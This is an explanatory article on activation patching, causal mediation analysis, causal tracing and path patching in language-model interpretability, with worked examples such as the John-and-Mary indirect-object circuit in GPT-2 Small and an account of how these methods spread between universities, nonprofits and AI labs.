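# How activation patching and causal abstraction methods moved between universities, nonprofits and AI labs

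## What it means to intervene inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by studying the computation inside it. Because a network is a computer program, a researcher can pause it partway, change one of its internal values, let it finish, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. Researchers call this an intervention.

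Six methods of intervention have spread unevenly among universities, nonprofits and the companies that train the largest models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The oldest, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics and splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, and a reader who understands it has most of what they need to understand the other five. Path patching restricts the copy to the connection between chosen components, and attribution patching uses calculus to estimate a patch's effect without running it. Causal scrubbing tests a whole proposed explanation by replacing every internal value that should be replaceable if the explanation is correct. Distributed alignment search looks for the direction or subspace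 in a network's internal values that plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm.

### A transformer as a running sum

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for every token in its vocabulary it produces a logit, a raw score that rises with the probability that this token comes next. In between lies a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from Anthropic, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

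new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

The term "residual stream" came into common use. The Bau Lab, a university group, uses Anthropic's post to teach a class on the structure of the transformer, though in it Elhage and colleagues trace the residual stream back to older academic networks.

An attention head moves information from the stream at one token's position to the stream at another's, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. A neuron is one unit in the other half of the layer, the feed-forward network or MLP, which processes each position separately. An activation is any value or vector that the model computes, such as a neuron's output, a head's output or the whole stream at one position. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. A gradient is the rate at which some output, such as a logit,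 changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount.

Each attention head's output is added to the residual stream as a separate term, so a researcher can replace it without changing the other terms from the same layer. Later layers then compute from the altered stream, so the effect on the model's output includes any changes the replacement causes in those layers.

### One patch from start to finish

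Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a competent model continues with " Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes " John" the sensible continuation. Nanda uses this pair in *Attribution Patching* to explain the method, borrowing the task from an earlier study of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The original sentence is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt, although nothing is wrong with it as a sentence. The two differ only in the name that determines the answer.

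The experiment measures the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", so a positive value means that the model favours Mary. The procedure takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as follows. The values in the last column are invented.

| Run | Prompt | What the researcher does | " Mary" minus " John" |
|---|---|---|---|
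| Clean | "... John gave the bag to" | Saves the activations | +3 |
| Corrupted | "... Mary gave the bag to" | Records the output | −3 |
| Patched | "... Mary gave the bag to" | Overwrites one activation with its saved clean value | +1.5 |

To compare patches across prompts and models, researchers put the result on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

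A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. This patch closed three quarters of the gap, although every other input to the model still pointed to John. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but restoring a head that pushes against the correct answer, for example, can give a negative score.

A score of 0.5 can be misleading. If the patch breaks the model so that it rates both names equally, the logit difference is 0 and the score is 0.5, which looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the logits of the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because anything that raises both names equally cancels out, and partly because it behaves roughly linearly. A component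 that adds 1 to the logit difference adds about 1 whatever the starting point, whereas the same component might shift the probability by one percentage point or by many.

Noise from the particular names is harder to cancel. John is a more common token than Mary, and Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small favoured John by about 1 logit, in an example where the total difference between the two names was about 3. Averaging over many prompts, including the same pairs with the names swapped, removes this bias.

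One patch tests one activation, so researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position, or every head, and plot the scores. When Nanda swept the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, only the position of the second "John", the one word that differs between the prompts, mattered in the early layers. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The sweep shows where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model computes from it. Sweeps can also take a lot of compute because every patch requires a full run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each of them separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs.

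The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences about the bag are in English and should be completed with a name, so the parts of the network that track those facts have nearly the same values in both runs, and swapping them has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds the components that track the language and may miss those that process the landmark.

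### Why an intervention shows more than a correlation

An easier way to study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Probes pick up correlations and may miss the causal variables, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems.

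In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose the activations at one layer predict refusal very accurately. Those activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that both shapes them and produces the refusal by a different route. Observing the model cannot distinguish these possibilities, however much data one collects. Researchers can distinguish them by setting the activations directly, because the earlier layer then no longer determines their values. If refusals become more or less common, the activations influence them.

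The same reasoning applies to the example of John and Mary. Many activations differ between the two prompts because one word differs, and a probe could learn to tell the prompts apart using most of them. Patching identifies the activations that change the answer.

An intervention shows only that changing a particular activation in a particular way, on particular prompts, shifts the output on average. It does not show that the activation is the only route to the behaviour, or that the finding holds for other kinds of prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a 2026 position paper, lists further assumptions that patching studies tend to leave unstated, including that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read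 as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

This has done little harm to the method's reputation. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call causal interventions the gold standard for finding which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same phrase for activation patching. Judging how far the method deserves that description takes controlled experiments.

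### Clean into corrupted, corrupted into clean

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the worked example, is often called denoising. It tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is called noising, to test whether damage at that point breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that one test is not simply the reverse of the other.

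In both circuits, components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In the first, C needs both A and B (an AND gate). Restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't bring back the correct answer, because B is still corrupted, and restoring only B fails for the same reason. Restoring C does bring it back, so denoising one component at a time finds C but misses A and B. Noising finds all three, because corrupting any one of them in a clean run removes the correct answer.

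If C needs only one of A and B (an OR gate), restoring either one is enough, so denoising finds all three components. Noising finds only C, because when either A or B is damaged, the other still supplies what C needs.

| Circuit | Clean into corrupted finds | Corrupted into clean finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs A or B | A, B and C | C |

Real models contain both AND arrangements, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements, where several heads do the same job. Some heads act as backups, doing little until another head fails and then taking over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked much less important than it was, though the remaining 30% was still large enough to see.

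The effect of a patch also depends on how deep in the network the component is. A late component's clean activation was computed from the clean activations of earlier components, so patching it alone can restore the answer even when the earlier components did most of the computation. A researcher who ran only that patch would find the end of the circuit and could mistake it for the whole circuit.

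Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call the results. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient and noising tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which calling a component necessary is a claim about what would have happened on one particular input without it, and making that claim requires a model of what stays fixed. But they also recommend running both directions, so the practical advice is the same for most purposes.

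### Ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders

Three neighbouring techniques turn up constantly in the labs' papers, sometimes beside patching and sometimes in its place.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Researchers call the last method resampling ablation. Resampling from a corrupted prompt is the same operation as patching an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, so the distinction between ablation and patching is partly a matter of naming.

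Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, to push the model's behaviour one way, for example towards refusal or politeness. It shows that the direction gives control over the behaviour, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the model may not use that direction when it is not being steered.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times larger than the original vector, according to Zhang and colleagues. They use SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the features remain candidates until someone tests them causally.

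Researchers can also use activation patching to test sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, since the procedure does not require the activation to belong to a head or a neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda list SAE features among the things one can swap. A lab that patches features is using the method in a form that its inventors did not describe, and any account of the method's adoption has to allow for that.

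### Three kinds of institution and a scale of adoption

The people who do this work are at universities, nonprofits and labs (the companies that train frontier models), or work independently. For some years they did not form one field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe an academic community that studied the insides of language models and a parallel one that called itself "mechanistic". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the scattered groups as increasingly converging under that name. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Tel Aviv University and the nonprofits EleutherAI and FAR AI.

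Affiliations can be hard to classify. The 2023 patching paper lists Fred Zhang at Berkeley, though he did the work during an internship at Google, and lists Nanda as independent. Nanda had begun the attribution patching project at Anthropic and finished it in a personal capacity. Start-ups such as Goodfire study interpretability without training frontier models, so they are not labs in this sense.

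Four grades describe how far a lab has taken up a method.

| Grade | What the lab's public work contains |
|---|---|
| Used as published | Staff apply the method in the form its inventors described |
| Used in altered form | Staff keep the causal test but change a substantial part, such as what they swap or how they compute the effect |
| Cited only | Staff mention the method without running it |
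| Absent | No trace of the method |

A method counts as standard practice when staff at two or more labs use it repeatedly in published work on their own models without justifying it again. The grade has to depend on what researchers did, whatever they called it. Activation patching, for example, is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, so a search for one name would miss much of its use.

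The scale's one serious weakness is that published work can understate what a lab does internally. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described a tougher vetting process that made it harder to publish, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more generally that frontier labs "are disclosing less". Outsiders cannot always fill the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what external evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

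The metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues counted papers and preprints led by AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars and found that only 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more. 许 (2026) reports this result in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, along with the objection that the count left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now publish. Much interpretability work appears there, so a fair grading has to include those sources, as well as the documents that labs issue when they release a model.

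The weakness affects some of the four grades more than others. If a lab's paper reports a patching experiment, somebody there ran one. "Absent" is much weaker evidence, because it covers both a method that nobody at the lab tried and a method that staff use every week on models they never write about. The DeepMind scientists said that the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, and an experiment with a published method reveals less than a new training technique would. The public record therefore probably understates patching less than it understates much of the labs' other work, but this is an inference from the labs' incentives that the record cannot confirm.

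## Publication record: from causal mediation analysis to activation patching

The idea behind activation patching comes from work in statistics on separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed the problem in 1992. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013), Judea Pearl gave the definitions that interpretability researchers still use.

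### Total, direct and indirect effects

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. An ordinary trial measures the two effects together. A manufacturer who wants to get rid of the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

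Write x for treatment, x\* for no treatment, Y for recovery and Z for aspirin intake. Y(x, Z(x\*)) is then the recovery of a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Averaged over patients, the three effects are:

total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x\*, Z(x\*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x\*)) − Y(x\*, Z(x\*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x\*, Z(x)) − Y(x\*, Z(x\*))

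Suppose that a patient takes one aspirin without the drug and three with it. The recovery score starts at 10. The drug adds 4 points and each aspirin adds 2, plus 1 more if the patient is on the drug, because the two help each other. (These numbers are invented.)

| Drug | Aspirins | Recovery score | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 12 | – |
| Yes | 3 | 23 | 11 (total effect) |
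| Yes | 1 | 17 | 5 (natural direct effect) |
| No | 3 | 16 | 4 (natural indirect effect) |

The direct and indirect effects sum to 9, 2 short of the total. The missing 2 points come from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin. The drug makes each of the two extra aspirins worth one more point, but this adds to the effect only when both the drug and the aspirin change. Without the interaction, the direct and indirect effects would be 4 each and the total would be 8. Pearl showed that the two effects always sum to the total in linear models, but may not in other models.

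The word "natural" means the mediator takes whatever value it would have taken by itself. Fixing the aspirin at one dose for everybody instead gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables fixed can never block the direct route. It had therefore seemed to have no practical meaning.

In medicine, the effects in the last two rows of the table are hard to measure because nobody can give an untreated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment without first seeing that same patient under treatment. Robins and Greenland had pointed out that this means testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible, and much of Pearl's paper is about the assumptions that let researchers estimate the effects anyway. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it on two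 different inputs and combine the runs as they like.

In the earlier John and Mary example, the clean prompt is the treatment, the corrupted prompt is its absence, and the patched activation is the mediator. The total effect is 3 − (−3) = 6 logits, and the indirect effect is 1.5 − (−3) = 4.5 logits. The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 0.75.

### Neurons as mediators

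*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this framework to language models. Jesse Vig was listed under Salesforce Research but had done the work at the Palo Alto Research Center. The other authors were at Harvard and two Israeli universities, the Technion and Tel Aviv University. Companies were therefore involved from the start, but not those that train frontier models.

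They studied gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces that word. To find the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They intervened at the position of the profession word in 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

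To study attention heads, the researchers used different sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They swapped "she" for "he" and replaced each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word. Later studies more often patch a head's output.

The effects were sparse. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were all in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all the neurons. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer, so they were mostly earlier in the model than those six heads.

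Neurons also had a far larger effect together than separately. In GPT-2 Small, their individual effects summed to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect across the GPT-2 models.

The scale may account for part of the neurons' synergy. Ratios multiply, so if a hundred neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, their individual effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by more than 130. On a logarithmic scale, which here is the logit difference, their effects would add. The heads' total effect in GPT-2 Small was only 0.25, and for effects that small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same result. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so the scale is probably not the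 whole explanation.

They also found that the direct and indirect effects of heads roughly summed to the total effect, which they called surprising in such a non-linear model. In terms of the drug example, the heads and the other routes interacted little. The main findings also held for two other models that predict the next word, but less consistently for models like BERT that fill in blanks.

Researchers had begun intervening on activations a little before 2020, when Vig and colleagues described mediation analysis as unexplored for deep language models. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first hints of the approach to 2017 and 2018. In 2018, for example, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to modify a network's activations. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular.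 Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers, so this history is partly a participant's account. Heimersheim and Nanda list other studies from 2019 and 2020 that used variants of the technique.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Belinkov also co-wrote the paper that made the technique widely known, with researchers at MIT and Northeastern University. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a model stores facts. They called their method causal tracing and presented it as mediation analysis, citing both Pearl and Vig.

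Their example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the first run, they saved the hidden state (the residual stream) at every layer and token position. In the second, they used the same prompt but added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which made it harder for the model to identify the landmark. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the clean hidden state at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest as usual. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.

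Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. This early effect was the new finding. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. When the researchers restored the outputs of the feed-forward layers (MLPs) and of attention separately at the early site, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

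Meng and colleagues also restored a hidden state while freezing the later MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which did not happen when they froze attention instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. In tests of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. It still preferred the true answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best in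 the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

A more detailed comparison did not confirm that tracing shows where to edit. Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts before comparing tracing with editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to overwrite at that layer.

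They found no such relationship. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME's scores varied little. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% may mostly reflect one bad layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those conditions the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best on a task they had designed to match it, in which the edit had to produce the correct answer despite a noised subject.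 Even there, they found it was better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Hase and colleagues themselves gave the main defence of tracing, which is that it answers a different question from the one editing poses. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Since information builds up over many layers, an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. They summarised the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

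This reply seems right, but it weakens the original argument. Meng and colleagues' measurements of indirect effects remain valid, because they describe what happened when the team restored a state. But ROME's success is no longer evidence of where facts are stored, and people who hoped to use tracing to choose where to edit have much less reason to run it. Hase and colleagues tested only two models and short English prompts, so the result could differ for other kinds of knowledge.

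Some researchers continued to choose layers this way. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of the damage edits cause, traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores in the first MLP, and edited that MLP.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raised a related doubt about localisation. Li and Subramani used fast approximations of patching to find the heads and MLPs that matter for six tasks. Removing the components identified for one task lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing those identified for another. Results for individual neurons were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The researchers note that this matters for model editing, which often assumes that a behaviour has its own separate components.

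### Five names for one operation

By 2024, the basic experiment of replacing a network's internal activations had at least five names. Heimersheim and Nanda list them together, though some have narrower meanings than others.

| Name | Associated work | What the name usually implies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Pearl; Vig and colleagues | The component is a mediator, and the result is an indirect effect |
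| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | A value from a "source" input goes into a run on a "base" input |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues | Clean states go into a run with a noised subject |
| Resampling ablation | Studies that test what breaks a behaviour | Corrupted values go into a clean run |
| Activation patching | Mechanistic interpretability in general | Any of the above |

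Researchers with different purposes named these methods. Vig and colleagues wanted to split an effect into direct and indirect parts. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, and developed a formal theory for testing this. Meng and colleagues wanted to find where a model stores facts.

The citations suggest that these groups did not always follow one another's work. In 2020, Vig and colleagues compared their approach with earlier causal studies by Giulianelli, Elazar and Feder. In 2022, Meng and colleagues reviewed much the same line of work, adding Vig's paper and one by Finlayson. Neither review mentions interchange interventions. Timing may explain the omission by Vig and colleagues, since the first interchange paper also appeared in 2020, but the omission by Meng and colleagues is harder to explain. Meng and colleagues did read work from the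 labs, and cited Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits for its account of how attention copies information.

An AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, supported three of the ROME paper's four authors, so the division was not simply between universities and AI safety groups either.

Researchers have made conflicting attempts to standardize the vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping "causal tracing", because some people use it only for the version with noise and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. They add that noise had mostly fallen out of use by 2024, partly because it sometimes failed to corrupt the answer. The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call the lack of a common lexicon unfortunate and suggest that "interchange intervention"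 is probably the most neutral term. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use "activation patching" broadly enough to include ablation with zeros or averages.

"Activation patching" is now the most common term. Which name researchers use matters less than how differently they apply it, since two papers that report "patching" a head may have replaced its output with quite different things.

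### When the labs picked it up

The January 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues is the earliest clear case of researchers at a frontier developer publishing work that used this method, although an earlier one may exist. Three of its four authors were at Google Research, including Peter Hase, a student researcher also affiliated with the University of North Carolina. The four researchers credited causal tracing to Meng and colleagues, thanked Kevin Meng and David Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them, and released their code through Google's account.

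The study counts as using the method as published because it kept the same noise, kind of restoration and dataset of facts. It does not show that Google used patching to study its own systems, because GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which was used for the robustness checks, both came from outside the company. Google DeepMind's circuit study of its own model, Chinchilla, followed later in 2023.

Publication dates probably lag behind the work inside the labs. Nanda's attribution patching project began at Anthropic, and looking for a faster way to patch suggests that people there had already done some patching.

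Credit for the method went to universities. A 2024 history by Mueller and colleagues organises the whole field around Pearl's mediation analysis and gives Vig and colleagues the central place in its rise. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote it with researchers who were mostly at universities, including Bau and Belinkov.

### How researchers describe it in 2025 and 2026

The procedure has remained much more useful than the findings about nurses and the Space Needle, which are now mainly of historical interest. Those findings concern models released between 2019 and 2021, and the same layers may not have the same function in current models.

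The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents activation patching as the main interpretability technique derived from causal inference. Li and Subramani write that researchers "typically use activation patching" to find important components, and cite Vig, Meng and the later circuit work together. Zhang and colleagues group patching with ablation as "causal attribution" and credit the approach to Vig. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, teaches patching as an application of causal mediation analysis. In its example, the reader moves "Paris" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum.

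Since 2022, the usual second input has changed from a noised copy of the first to another prompt. The direction of patching varies. *PatchLens* tests whether an activation is enough to produce an answer, as Meng and colleagues did, while Li and Subramani describe putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Researchers now commonly complain about how much computation patching takes. Li and Subramani call patching the typical method but used less compute-intensive approximations for their own experiments.

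Interactions made the parts fall short of the total in the drug example, and they remain a problem in activation patching. Suppose patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers often reuse that number when they describe a whole circuit, which assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally cannot test this assumption. In an idealised case with linear connections and a limited class of possible mechanisms, such patches miss 30.0% of the dimensions along which mechanisms can differ when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

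Single patches worked better on real models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, they always detected at least a trace of the interactions that the researchers considered. But in 171 of those runs, the expected interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both places together.

Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on two groups of heads in GPT-2 Small that help it choose between names, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The researchers changed an earlier head and remeasured how much a later one contributed. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

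## Publication record: path patching and causal scrubbing at Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI safety, introduced path patching and causal scrubbing in 2022. Activation patching could already show which parts of a model affect an answer. Redwood's researchers wanted to explain a behaviour from prompt to answer, so they also needed to know which attention heads pass information to which, and to have a way to test the explanation.

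### A circuit for choosing the right name

The example of John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which called the task indirect object identification. All five researchers worked at Redwood, and Jacob Steinhardt was also at UC Berkeley. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 logits.

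One can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 Small does roughly this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. They sorted the heads into seven classes, described here for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

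| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
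| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They began by patching only the direct route from each head to the logits. Replacing any of three heads this way sharply lowered the logit difference, and they called these the name movers. Replacing two others raised it. They then looked for heads that feed the name movers' queries, the part of an attention head that determines which earlier words it draws on, and found the four S-inhibition heads. In two more rounds, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then the previous token heads.

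Path patching showed which heads were connected, but the researchers needed other experiments to learn what each head did. For example, they took the model's internal state at a name and computed what a name mover head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

For the S-inhibition heads, they built prompts that changed either the position of the repeated name or the name itself, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts. A simple sum predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

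logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the opposite one. "Name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The heads therefore pass the name movers information mainly about where the repeated name is, and to a lesser extent about which name it is.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the name instead. They guessed that the model had learned this from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, found similar compensation between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect.

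### Path patching with three components

A sender head can feed a receiver head both directly and through a third head. Ordinary activation patching of the sender also changes the third head, so it measures both routes together. Path patching measures only the direct connection.

In this toy network, the bystander outputs twice the sender's value, and the receiver outputs the sender's value plus the bystander's. The final score is the sum of all three. The sender outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the new one.

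| Run | Sender | Bystander | Receiver | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Original prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3. Original prompt, to get the receiver's new value | Replaced: 0 | Frozen: 2 | Recomputed: 2 | Not used |
| 4. Original prompt, to measure the effect | Recomputed: 1 | Recomputed: 2 | Replaced: 2 | 5 |

In the third run, the researcher gives the sender its value from the new prompt but holds the bystander at its original value, so the change can reach the receiver only through the direct connection. In the fourth run, the sender and bystander behave normally, and the receiver keeps the value saved from the third run. Any later component would respond to that value as usual. The score falls from 6 to 5, so the direct connection accounts for 1 point. Patching the sender in the ordinary way would have lowered the score to 0.

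Wang and colleagues froze only attention heads in the third run and recomputed the feed-forward layers (MLPs), so a route through an MLP still counted as direct. Their new prompts used the same sentence with three unrelated names. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### How complete was the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by keeping its heads and replacing every other head's output with its average over the prompts with unrelated names. They asked for three things:

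- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone should do about as well as the whole model. It reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46 logits.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two performing alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original logit difference.
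- **Minimality:** every head should matter once some set of other heads is gone. Each one then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some barely exceeded that.

A naive circuit with no backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1 logits, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing heads at random easily showed it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete, partly because leaving out heads that work against the correct answer can improve the score.

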